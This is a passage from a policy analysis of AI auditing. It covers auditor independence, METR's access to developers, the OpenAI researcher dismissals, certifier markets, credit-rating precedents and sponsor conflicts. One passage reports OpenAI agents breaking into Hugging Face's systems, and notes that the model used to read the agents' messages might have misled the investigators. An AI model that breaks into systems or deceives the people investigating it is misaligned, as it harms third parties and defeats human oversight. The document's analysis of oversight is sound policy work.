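Towards the end, the colleges also took unannounced readings at some of the plants under the old system. The researchers could then compare the auditors' figures with independent ones in both groups.

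Auditors reported that 93% of the plants under the old system met the legal limit for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Many of the auditors' figures were between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to show compliance without looking suspiciously good.

| Result | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
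| Colleges' particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as legal | 29% | About 5% |

The reform greatly reduced false reporting but did not end it, since auditors still reported far more plants just below the particulate limit than the colleges did.

Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal when they worked under the reformed system. Because the same firms reported differently when their incentives changed, the results cannot come only from more honest firms joining the reform.

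About six months after the last audits, the reformed plants also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). The reduction was mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. A few extremely high readings in the comparison group explain part of the gap, and capping the most extreme values reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

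### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment cannot separate the effects of assignment, central payment and re-checks because every plant in the reformed group received all three. The researchers had too few plants to test each part separately. They also argue that each part depends on the others. If a plant could still choose its auditor, re-checks would give weak protection because a reputation for leniency would still attract customers. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring. Without re-checks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a private payment from the plant.

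The evidence on two parts of the reform is weaker. Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been falling, but it jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy. Auditors also reported more accurately on plants under the old system if the colleges had recently re-checked one of their clients there. Neither comparison was randomized, so something else may have caused the changes.

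The experiment shows that auditors produced many false reports when plants chose and paid them and hardly anyone checked their work. It therefore does not prove that payment by the client was enough on its own to bias the audits. A legislature that introduced central payment but still let developers choose their auditors would be relying on a combination the researchers did not test.

### What carries over to AI

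Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries. One that probably does apply is that qualifications, rotation and the threat of losing a certificate may not keep auditors honest if leniency still wins them business. Illinois requires auditors to be competent but does not require rotation or a certificate, so it has fewer of these safeguards than Gujarat had before the reform.

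The pressure on an AI auditor could be greater. A team in Gujarat could audit up to 15 plants a year, so it might lose a fifteenth of its work if one client left, while an AI auditor with two clients would lose half. But journalists and researchers watch AI developers much more closely than textile factories, which makes inventing a result riskier.

Re-checks would be harder to apply to AI audits. The colleges could measure the same chimney with the same method and compare the two numbers. A second evaluator could repeat a test of whether a model helps a novice make a virus, if it had access to the same version of the model. But there is no comparable number for whether a developer has "substantially complied" with its own safety framework. Paying auditors for accuracy would therefore work better for evaluations of models than for audits of companies.

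The factories also had good reason to fear an honest report, because the board had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of them in the year before the study. Making AI audits more truthful might change little if regulators rarely acted on them.

### METR takes no fees but needs access

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Most of its income comes from foundations and individual donors, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. It has not taken money from AI companies and does not accept donations from employees of frontier developers. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it also takes no compensation for its risk assessments.

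This removes the fee as a source of conflict, but METR still depends on the companies for access. Rif Saurous, a METR staff member, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors want to keep working with AI companies and are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with them, CalMatters reported. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in".

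Saurous's testimony carries some weight because he was describing a weakness of his own organisation. Bauer-Kahan's account is second-hand and includes no names. Neither person gave an example of an evaluator softening or omitting a finding, so their statements are evidence of pressure but not of biased results.

A developer can limit what outside investigators study even when it does not pay them, as METR's largest investigation in 2026 shows. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a software company. OpenAI let staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine internal records of the attack. They took no payment from OpenAI, but they agreed to study only how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. The agreement did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how much damage the attack did or how well OpenAI had investigated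 it.

OpenAI also provided about $400,000 in free model credits, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The investigators had six days to study about 1,200 agents and over 70,000 messages, so they used an OpenAI model to read the messages. A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them. METR could not spend the credits on salaries, but without them it would have had to pay for the computing some other way or read far fewer messages.

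*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Pacifici, 2026) reproduces METR's statement that, apart from redactions noted in the report, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. According to *Контроль замість безпеки*, RBC-Ukraine's summary of Reuters reporting, OpenAI changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis, though the researchers said the main conclusions stayed the same.

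### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he alleged that OpenAI had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, adding that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni alleged that OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

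OpenAI said it dismissed the three safety researchers because they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", not because they had raised safety concerns. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation.

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI was investigating a leak about the design of its models. Balesni says the company's investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked on METR's investigation, as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him. Some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on Signal, an app that OpenAI had not approved. OpenAI said this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice. Greenblatt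 denied leaking confidential information to reporters.

Wang's case may have had little to do with evaluators. She said OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She also said she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier and had opened one sensitive message by mistake. OpenAI said it did not object to the access itself.

The three researchers say OpenAI never explained in writing what information they had mishandled. These accounts don't show whether OpenAI was enforcing a reasonable secrecy rule or punishing people for being too open with evaluators.

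The dismissals could affect later investigations in either case. Evaluators learn a lot from employees, who know which tests produced awkward results and which colleagues objected to a release. Korbak says his former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders, and he wants companies to write clear rules for contact with auditors. OpenAI says it remains committed to outside evaluation and agrees with the recommendations the three made in a letter after they were dismissed. A written list of what employees may discuss with an evaluator would help protect both the company's secrets and its staff.

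### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, an arrangement known as embedded evaluation. Amodei said these evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence".

The terms discussed in early negotiations were less generous. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to competitors. One proposed safeguard was for the developer's employees to watch the evaluators at work, which could make it hard for evaluators to talk frankly with other staff. Reuters also saw an existing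 contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports, but that it normally redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

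On 15 October, Anthropic announced terms for METR that were much closer to Amodei's promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may publicly dispute them without revealing the redacted material.

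METR is in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less access but can also publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the current review.

A careful developer might reasonably start a new evaluator with limited access, but the tiers also make future access a reward that the developer controls. An evaluator that wants a higher tier has a reason to be agreeable during the review the company uses to judge it, even if the company doesn't pay it.

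Anthropic compared the METR arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But a bank examiner works for a public authority, whereas METR has access because Anthropic invited it. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected to the comparison in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He said that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" because they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Six people could still examine a few important risks well, especially if they published a list of what they had not examined.

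METR's access at Anthropic also excludes customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture, or basic design. The researchers OpenAI dismissed had warned that new architectures might make it harder for people to follow a model's reasoning, so an architecture may be evidence of a serious risk as well as a developer's most valuable secret.

Later in October, OpenAI said it had run its own pilot with embedded researchers from METR and Redwood Research. According to The Wall Street Journal, METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

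### Should the state license and assign auditors?

In November 2026, Newsom released a report of recommendations called *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. It proposes that the state set baseline standards and that AI companies undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CalMatters reports that it also recommends licensing IVOs and revoking the licences of those that are not independent or expert enough.

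Licensing would let the state exclude an unsuitable auditor before a developer hired it. But the state would need examiners with scarce technical skills, and slow or expensive applications could discourage small laboratories. Licensing alone would not be enough, since Gujarat's auditors filed false reports even though they too could lose their certificates.

The November report's recommendation on assignment is more tentative. It says only that the state should "consider" having officials choose the auditor for each evaluation instead of letting the developer hire one. As with random assignment in Gujarat, a mild report would then no longer help an auditor win the next contract.

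However, Gujarat's researchers could use a lottery because any certified team could measure a factory's pollution. In an AI audit, an expert in biological weapons might be the wrong person to judge how well a developer guards its models against theft. The state could hold a separate lottery for each subject among the bodies qualified to audit it, but if there were only two, the developer would have a good idea of whom to please.

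Developers would have to show their secrets to an organisation they had not chosen, perhaps one that also worked for a competitor. The law could let them object for specific reasons, such as a past leak, though frequent objections would give them back some control over the choice. Officials might also favour certain auditors or face political pressure to choose a lenient one, and choosing by lottery would limit both problems.

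An assigned evaluator could still want favours from a developer outside the compulsory audit. METR, for example, uses developers' models for its own research and could worry about losing that access after a harsh report. A law could reduce this pressure by protecting evaluators' research access as well as their audit work, but the state would then have to decide how much access each evaluator deserved.

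### Who else could pay?

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool. She argues that AI audits could otherwise repeat the mistakes of credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Anthropic has also supported pooled funding. In such a scheme, a public office might charge each large developer according to its revenue and pay every auditor a fixed rate.

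The planned budget of AVERI, the institute that promotes outside audits, is about $460,000 per employee per year. As a rough estimate based on that rate, six evaluators at each of eight companies would cost about $22 million a year, or $2.8 million per company. That is about 0.6% of revenue for the smallest company the Illinois law covers. Computing would cost extra, and the Hugging Face investigation used $400,000 worth within days.

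If the office set the fee too low, auditors might skip tests, as they did in Gujarat, and if it set the fee too high, developers could fairly complain about waste. Voluntary contributions would let companies threaten to leave the pool, so a compulsory levy would be safer. Money from the state budget would avoid dependence on the industry, but legislators could cut it in a bad year. The Gujarat researchers raised the money for their own pool for two years, so their experiment did not show whether a government could maintain one.

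The November report recommends a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors. The money would go to CalCompute, a public computing project meant to widen access to AI, rather than into a pool that funds audits. If a developer paid $2 million for an audit and the surcharge was 5%, CalCompute would receive $100,000, and the developer would still pay its auditor directly. The surcharge would raise nothing from METR's assessments, which have no fee, and would add the most to the cost of the most thorough paid audits. A levy on revenue instead would not penalise a developer for buying a better audit.

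Donations are another alternative, and they have let METR choose its own research. But donors may not want to pay for routine audits of rich companies every year, and their views about AI could influence which risks an evaluator studies. A donor worried about loss of control, for example, might be less interested in an audit of a developer's staffing.

### Several evaluators and the right to publish

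More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed an open letter in September 2026 asking for evaluators to be more independent. Jefferson Public Radio reports that the signers urged developers to give several groups the same access as their own safety employees, to let evaluators control what they publish, and to use evaluators that disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. The signers also wanted evaluators to be protected from retaliation by the companies, according to RBC-Ukraine.

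If three groups study the same model, a developer gains less by excluding the most critical one, and a mild report looks odd beside two harsh ones. Siegel-Singh also wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge their work, which could partly replace Gujarat's re-checks.

Using several groups would cost more, take more of the developer's staff time and give more people a chance to leak secrets. The groups might also all depend on the same company's goodwill, which would make their agreement less reassuring. Reuters says the companies and evaluators discussed barring embedded evaluators from working at two developers at the same time. That would protect trade secrets but make this dependence worse, because it could leave a small evaluator with only one developer to work with and a strong reason not to upset it.

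Publication rights cost less, and they directly address the fear that a company will bury a finding. METR proposed in October that developers also allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. These rights would help readers notice when a developer had obstructed an investigation, but they would not make an evaluator use them, and one that hoped to be invited back could still soften its wording.

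The companies have good reason to oppose publishing audit reports in full, because a report could teach criminals how to misuse a model or show competitors how to copy it. METR's right to dispute Anthropic's redactions is a useful compromise, but Anthropic still decides what to remove. In an opinion article for Financial Express, a start-up investor proposed that an independent reviewer with security expertise make that decision when publication could cause harm. The reviewer would also have to see the secret material, which adds another possible source of leaks, and a slow decision could delay an urgent warning. Setting a short deadline and publishing the undisputed findings immediately would reduce the delay.

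## Does competition between certifiers raise or lower standards?

Supporters of licensed certifiers expect competition to produce better and cheaper ways of checking AI systems. Critics expect it to reward the most lenient certifiers, as they say happened with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The result depends mostly on how likely a lenient certifier is to lose its licence and how much the licence is worth. There are also so few developers of advanced AI that there may be little competition between certifiers.

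### The case for a market

Gillian Hadfield, who advises Fathom, and Jack Clark of Anthropic first proposed a market of licensed private regulators in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Their later article *Regulatory Markets* (2023, revised 2026) argues that legislatures write technical rules too slowly to keep up with AI, and that leaving the rules to industry standards bodies, which have more expertise, lets companies decide how much discrimination or danger the public must accept.

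They propose splitting the work between the government and private regulators. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses several private regulators that have shown they can achieve it. Every company in the field must hire one, but can choose which and can switch. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency, using methods they develop themselves. The government keeps measuring the results and can restrict, suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients have too many accidents.

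Hadfield and Clark also describe a market in which firms attack AI models to test whether the models could help someone make a biological weapon. An expert group would license a firm only if its work "warrants high confidence" that the model could resist such misuse. One firm might employ biologists to question the model, while another trained an AI to search for weaknesses. If the second firm met the standard at half the price, it would win customers and the first would have to improve. Hadfield and Clark doubt that a public agency would develop such methods, because governments are poorly suited to taking the financial risks that innovation requires.

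Competition could also make supervision easier. Officials might oversee five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and each regulator would have a reason to expose a rival that was cheating.

Clark works for a company that such a market would regulate, and Hadfield's CV (2026) lists a part-time research post at Google. Developers would presumably prefer to choose their own regulator, but that does not make the argument wrong.

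Fathom's IVO model applies the same theory but makes participation voluntary for developers. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman expect legal protection, cheaper insurance and customers' purchasing rules to attract them. An Ohio bill would provide such legal protection by presuming that a developer exercised reasonable care if it had submitted to verification by an IVO. Several IVOs would compete for licences to verify each outcome, and the government could revoke a licence if an IVO's plan was misleading, its independence was compromised or its methods became obsolete. Fathom has suggested that such a market could create a "race to the top", in its announcement of an episode of *The Cognitive Revolution Podcast*.

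The history that Hadfield and Freedman cite supports only part of this. Their examples include FINRA, a private body that regulates thousands of US brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and ICANN, which manages internet names. These are evidence that a private body can regulate an industry under public authority, but because neither has to compete for clients, they are not evidence that several competing bodies would do it well.

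### Scholl's case against it

Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, also defended the model in Transformer, an AI policy publication, arguing that IVOs working to government standards could "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, replied that the fact that vaccines are safe has not protected them from politics.

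Keller Scholl is an independent policy analyst who studied the economics of AI for his doctorate. His main objection is that certifiers will do the minimum the government demands, as quickly and cheaply as they can, because "anything else is bad business".

Hadfield and Clark partly agree. They write that private regulators would not compete on quality, because each would have to achieve the outcome the government sets to keep its licence. Both sides therefore expect certifiers to supply the minimum, but they disagree about whether the government can set a high enough minimum and notice when a certifier falls below it.

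Officials can probably judge private regulators of self-driving cars by their results, because accidents are common enough to compare one regulator's clients with another's. But an AI catastrophe may happen only once or never. If five years pass without anyone using a model to build a biological weapon, officials cannot tell whether the certifiers did good work or nobody tried. The expert group would have to judge the quality of the tests instead, which takes technical knowledge that governments lack. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still have to recruit experts, so their model only reduces this problem.

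Companies can also game an outcome that is easy to measure. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) presents a mathematical model of how AI providers respond to a regulator's tests. It finds that providers can game some requirements by randomising, including a minimum accuracy for the worst-served group.

Suppose the law requires 75% accuracy for both men and women. One program scores 90% for women and 65% for men, and another scores the reverse, so both fail. A company that chose between them at random for each user would average 77.5% for each group and pass, without improving either program. A certifier that hoped to keep the company as a client would have little reason to point this out, though the model does not include competing certifiers.

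Scholl also objects that an IVO could punish a developer only by giving up its own fee. Hadfield and Clark's private regulators could fine their clients, who could not simply leave the scheme. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats developers' freedom to stay out of certification as a second kind of competition, between the whole certification market and the existing legal system. This would push certifiers to offer something useful, but a demanding standard would attract few developers unless the reward was large. The first version of SB 813 offered a very large reward, at the expense of people a certified product might injure.

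Competition would raise standards only if customers preferred the stricter certifier. Scholl compares AI with construction, where a builder may want a lax fire code but the buyer does not want the building to burn down. But some AI buyers might choose a lightly checked product for its extra features, since much of the damage from a catastrophic failure would fall on other people.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues for independent certification and proposes that purchasing rules, investors and insurers take account of certificates. Insurers seem the most promising of these, because an unreliable certificate could cost them money. They would have much less reason to care about disasters their policies excluded.

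### Credit ratings before 2008

Scholl's main precedent is the credit rating agencies. Before the 2008 crisis, banks combined loans into securities and paid an agency to rate them. The top rating, AAA, marked a security as extremely safe for investors. Scholl writes that if an agency's employee thought a security did not deserve it, the bank would go to a more compliant competitor. An agency that refused the rating would have lost its share of a booming market, whereas any penalty for granting it was years away.

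The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 later lost that rating. This figure does not show how many of the ratings were wrong because of leniency, since a strict agency could also have failed to foresee the fall in house prices.

*How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examined competition more directly, using corporate ratings from a period when a third agency, Fitch, was gaining market share from Moody's and Standard & Poor's. The two older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting defaults. Standards therefore fell as competition increased, though something other than Fitch's growth may have contributed.

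Scholl writes that the government certified the rating agencies, just as it would certify IVOs. Hadfield and Clark also treat the agencies as a warning, but they blame the lack of formal government oversight and the agencies' legal protection from liability for their errors. These accounts are compatible, because regulators had given certain agencies' ratings an official role without checking closely how the agencies produced them. The precedent is therefore strong evidence against licensing certifiers and then leaving them alone, but weaker evidence against a scheme in which the state tests their work and takes away licences.

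Congress changed the supervision of rating agencies more than their incentives. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 set up an office at the SEC to examine each agency every year and made it easier for investors to sue the agencies. It also required the SEC to study ways of assigning agencies to securities, but the SEC did not introduce such a system. The companies that issue securities still usually choose and pay the agency.

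Scholl argues that the rating agencies' penalties came late and never threatened their survival. In 2015, seven years after the crash, Standard & Poor's paid almost $1.4 billion to settle government claims about its ratings, and it stayed in business. Accounting firms can pay much less. Scholl cites the accountants for FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, who paid a fine of $745,000.

### When does leniency pay?

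The figures in this example are invented. Lenient audits win a certifier extra business worth $3 million in profit each year. If the state discovers the leniency and revokes its licence, the certifier loses future profits worth $40 million. Leniency pays if:

extra yearly chance of losing the licence × value of the licence < yearly gain from leniency

Leniency is profitable for the certifier only if the chance of losing its licence is below 7.5%. The expected cost of leniency is $2 million a year at a 5% chance and $4 million at 10%. Other changes can matter as much as this chance.

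| Case | Expected yearly cost of leniency | Does leniency pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of losing the licence | $2 million | Yes |
| 10% chance | $4 million | No |
| 5% chance, plus a 1% chance of a $150 million court judgment | $3.5 million | No |
| 10% chance, but the loss comes ten years later | About $1.5 million | Yes |
| 10% chance, but the licence is worth only $20 million | $2 million | Yes |

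The fourth row discounts future losses at 10% a year, roughly as an investor might. This shows why Scholl's point about late penalties is important. At that rate, a $40 million loss ten years away is equivalent to a loss of about $15 million today, and the manager who approved the lenient audits may have retired by the time it arrives.

A lenient certifier loses its licence only if the state discovers the leniency and acts on it. Suppose the state has a 20% chance of re-testing a lenient audit, a re-test reveals the problem half the time, and officials then revoke the licence in half of those cases. The certifier would have a 5% chance of losing its licence over that audit. The state could raise that to 10% by doubling the number of re-tests or by revoking the licence every time it found a problem.

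Published results would let researchers and rival certifiers look for problems the state had missed. Whistleblowers could reveal what a re-test would not, such as a manager's instruction to leave out a finding. But employees who expect to lose their jobs for speaking up may stay silent, so the value of whistleblowing depends on legal protection.

Liability can deter leniency even if officials do nothing, because injured people or investors can sue. But a small certifier facing a $150 million judgment would go bankrupt and lose only what it owns. Compulsory insurance would cover more of the damage, and an insurer might refuse to cover a careless certifier.

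The last row of the table shows a drawback of competition. If new certifiers enter the market and profits fall, each licence is worth less, so a certifier has less to fear from losing it. The state would then need to catch lenient certifiers more often. In this example, halving the value of the licence raises the break-even chance from 7.5% to 15%.

If the state assigned auditors, as in the Gujarat experiment, they would lose most of their commercial incentive to be lenient. Scholl objects that this would also remove the competition that is supposed to drive innovation. He is partly right, because certifiers could no longer win clients with better methods, but if their fees were fixed, they could still make more money by finding cheaper methods.

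### A market with very few certifiers

Hadfield and Clark warn that competition may fail if only two or three companies develop a particular kind of AI. Frontier AI is close to this. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed framework that relies on private assessors, counts roughly five frontier laboratories. It suggests that government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private system built from scratch.

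If five certifiers split five developers equally, each would depend on its only client. If there were two certifiers, the state could hardly close one without giving the other a monopoly. Scholl says governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because they feared having too few left. They had seen how quickly Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the failed energy company Enron, disappeared when its clients left.

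Concentration among certifiers has mixed effects on their incentive to be lenient. A certifier with few rivals has a more valuable licence to protect, and its clients have fewer alternatives if it is strict. But officials who depend on it are less likely to revoke that licence. Even if its audits were honest, it could charge high fees or make developers wait months for a certificate.

The shortage of experts makes concentration more likely. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that too few people are qualified to meet the most demanding proposals, such as a Massachusetts bill that would require yearly compliance audits and independent evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told her that "the AI universe is a very small one".

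Rules against conflicts of interest could shrink the pool further. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* suggests legally capping the share of a private regulator's staff who have worked in the AI industry, to prevent AI companies from gaining too much influence over the regulator.

The first certifier to enter the market could hire many of the available experts. Officials would become familiar with its tests, and a later applicant might have to explain every way its own methods differed. Developers that had connected their systems to the first certifier's tools would have to pay to replace those tools if they switched. The first certifier could therefore influence the standard in practice even if the law didn't specify a method.

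Hadfield and Clark propose limits on market share and rules that make it easier to switch certifiers. With five developers of equal size, a 40% limit would require at least three certifiers. They also expect a global market to support more competition, because a certifier could obtain licences in several countries. A global market could work well for facial recognition, which has many suppliers, but certifiers of frontier AI would compete for many of the same few developers wherever they were licensed.

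The state could also set the number of certifiers directly, as Connecticut's pilot does by limiting it to five. According to Fathom, a federal bill called the FRONTIER Act would license competing organisations and hold them to a single public standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk. Irwin reports that the bill is unlikely to pass in this Congress.

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are working on a more gradual plan, under which the government would do some of the checks itself until there were enough IVOs. This could prevent the first private certifier from gaining a monopoly. It would also give officials experience of testing models, which they would need later to judge the IVOs' tests. But the government might do the work badly or too slowly at first, since it would be recruiting from the same small group of experts.

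### How a sponsor's certifier would fare

A certifier tied to the law's sponsor would gain least under open, well-supervised competition, because it would earn ordinary profits and could lose its licence as easily as any other firm.

If certifiers competed by being lenient, the sponsor's certifier would have to match its rivals or lose clients. But a scandal at any certifier could discredit the law and reduce demand for every certifier's audits, so the sponsor might support stricter supervision of the whole market. It would still profit from leniency at its own certifier if nobody found out.

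The sponsor would profit most if there were few certifiers and its own was among the first. It would know what the law was likely to require before most other people did, so its certifier could hire experts and prepare its methods early. Fathom is not known to own a certifier, so this is hypothetical for SB 813.

A sponsor's position on re-testing and published results would be better evidence of its motives than its support for high entry requirements, because re-testing and publication expose its own certifier to the same scrutiny as its rivals.

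## What rules would stop sponsors and affiliates from profiting?

In California, a bill's sponsor must report what it spends on lobbying, but not whether its director owns a company that the bill would enrich. Legislators could easily require that disclosure, though the company could still profit. They could also bar a sponsor's affiliates from the market the bill creates for a few years. That would remove some of the profit, but it might exclude scarce experts and provoke a lawsuit over the right to petition the government.

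### What lobbying reports reveal

California's Political Reform Act requires reports from anyone who employs a lobbyist and from anyone else who pays $5,000 or more in a quarter to influence state laws or regulations (Public.Law, *Government Code section 86115*).

An organisation that employs lobbyists must register. Under Public.Law's *Government Code section 86105*, a business must describe what it does, and a trade association with 50 or fewer members must name them. A campaign group must state its purposes and identify any industry or economic group that supplies most of its money or members. An auditing firm that registers to lobby for an audit law would therefore have to disclose its business, but a campaign group would not have to disclose that its director owns a third of an auditing firm.

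The later reports cover spending. Public.Law's *Government Code section 86116* lists payments to lobbyists and lobbying firms, political contributions of $100 or more, and spending that benefits officials. The California Fair Political Practices Commission's *Reports by Lobbyist Employers and Persons Spending $5,000 or More* adds the bills the organisation lobbied on and the names of anyone it paid $2,500 or more for other help, such as research or advertising. The director's firm would be named if the campaign group paid it $10,000 for a study in favour of the bill, but not if no money changed hands. The regulation mentions shares only as a form of pay, counting stock options that replace wages towards a salary.

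Both sections let the Commission ask for other information consistent with the law's purposes, so it could perhaps add a question about ownership without new legislation. Recent amendments do not add one. Greenberg Traurig's *2026 California Campaign And Political Law Update* (2026) highlights one change for lobbying organisations, which increases the type size on certain gift notices from 8 to 10 points.

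Another new law, AB 775, which covers payments that an official asks someone to make, for instance to a charity, is closer to the problem. According to Mondaq's *Compliance Notes* (2026), the official must report any known role that they, their family or their staff have in the non-profit that receives the money. A legislator who raised $5,000 for a bill's sponsor would have to report that his wife sat on its board, but not that its director owned a certifier.

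### Disclosure in the bill analysis

Committee staff can disclose a sponsor's interest even if no lobbying form requires it, as they did with SB 813. In April 2025, the California Senate Judiciary Committee described Fathom as "an entity with hopes of becoming an MRO", a private certifier under that version of the bill. It also reported that Fathom considered itself one of only a handful of organisations with the necessary expertise.

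The committee's analysis is evidence that Fathom, the sponsor of SB 813, hoped in 2025 to become a certifier, though Fathom's website does not mention such a plan. This was at least a potential conflict of interest for the sponsor. Certification would have been voluntary under the bill, but near-total immunity from lawsuits would have been a strong reason to get it. As a charity, Fathom has no shareholders, but certification fees could have paid for its growth. The signed act gives certifiers much less power, and it is unclear whether Fathom still wants to be one.

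Three groups that opposed the bill wrote that perhaps no organisation in the country except the sponsor could meet its requirements. The Attorney General would have had to designate at least one certifier, so a sole qualified applicant could have been almost certain of being designated.

The committee approved an amended bill 10–0, according to the state legislation database Open States. Under the amendments, the Attorney General would have written conflict-of-interest rules for certifiers, including requirements to report on their directors, donors and income from certification. The stated aim was independence from the AI industry, and the amendments did not stop Fathom from applying. Under the signed act, as published by GovBuddy, the Government Operations Agency is to consider how certifiers manage conflicts, but the text no longer mentions their directors or donors.

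The legislature could make this kind of disclosure routine. Before a bill's first hearing, its sponsor would list any stake that the sponsor, its officers or its main donors held in a business likely to sell what the bill required, and staff would print the list beside the sponsor's name. A complete list would have revealed Hendrycks' stake in Gray Swan before he testified for SB 1047.

Staff could not easily verify the answers on a sponsor's disclosure form, and the sponsor may not know what its donors own. Legislators may also read the form and do nothing. The paperwork would cost little, but opponents might quote the form instead of arguing about the bill.

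### Divestment before the vote

A sponsor's officer who sells his shares in a certifier no longer gains when the certifier wins customers. The sale should happen before work on the bill starts, or at least before the first hearing, if it is to have much effect on the drafting. The audit clause may be settled months before the final vote.

The sale price matters as much as the date, because a seller can profit from a bill before it passes. Suppose a stake is worth $1 million without the law and $2.4 million with it, and buyers think the bill has an even chance of passing. They might pay $1.7 million, including $700,000 for the prospect of the law. The seller could forgo that gain by returning the shares to the company at their value without the bill, though someone would have to estimate that value. The rule would also need to prohibit sales to relatives and agreements to buy the shares back.

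Divesting may cost a founder a great deal, because shares in a young company are hard to sell and she may have worked for years at a low salary in return for them. The state also could not safely require her to sell before speaking to a legislator. It could instead make the sale a condition of her company's later designation, and she could then keep the shares if the company never applied. Gray Swan announced Hendrycks' divestment as his own decision, and no law required it.

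### A waiting period for affiliates

Under this rule, the state would refuse to designate a sponsor's affiliate for, say, three years after the law took effect. Other firms would have time to win customers, and a sponsor would gain less by writing criteria that only its affiliate could meet.

The delay would reduce the value of a certifier by less than one might expect. If its profits would otherwise stay level forever and an investor discounts future money at 10% a year, losing the first *n* years removes this share of its value:

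1 − 1/1.1ⁿ

A three-year delay would reduce a certifier's value by about 25%, for example from $8 million to $6 million. A delay of about seven years would halve it. The real loss could be larger, since clients may stay with the firms they hired first.

A ban on designating affiliates also has little effect where certifiers can work without designation. In California, an affiliate refused IVO status could still register under AB 1405 and sell compliance audits. Illinois doesn't designate certifiers, so its legislature would have to forbid developers from hiring an affiliate. Neither a designation ban nor a hiring ban would cover a company that sells testing tools.

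### The right to petition

A law barring people with a financial interest from lobbying would stop much existing lobbying, and it would almost certainly violate the First Amendment, which protects the right to petition the government. Limiting who can be a certifier is legally safer because the sponsor can still campaign for whatever it likes, but a dispute over federal advisory committees shows that such limits carry some legal risk.

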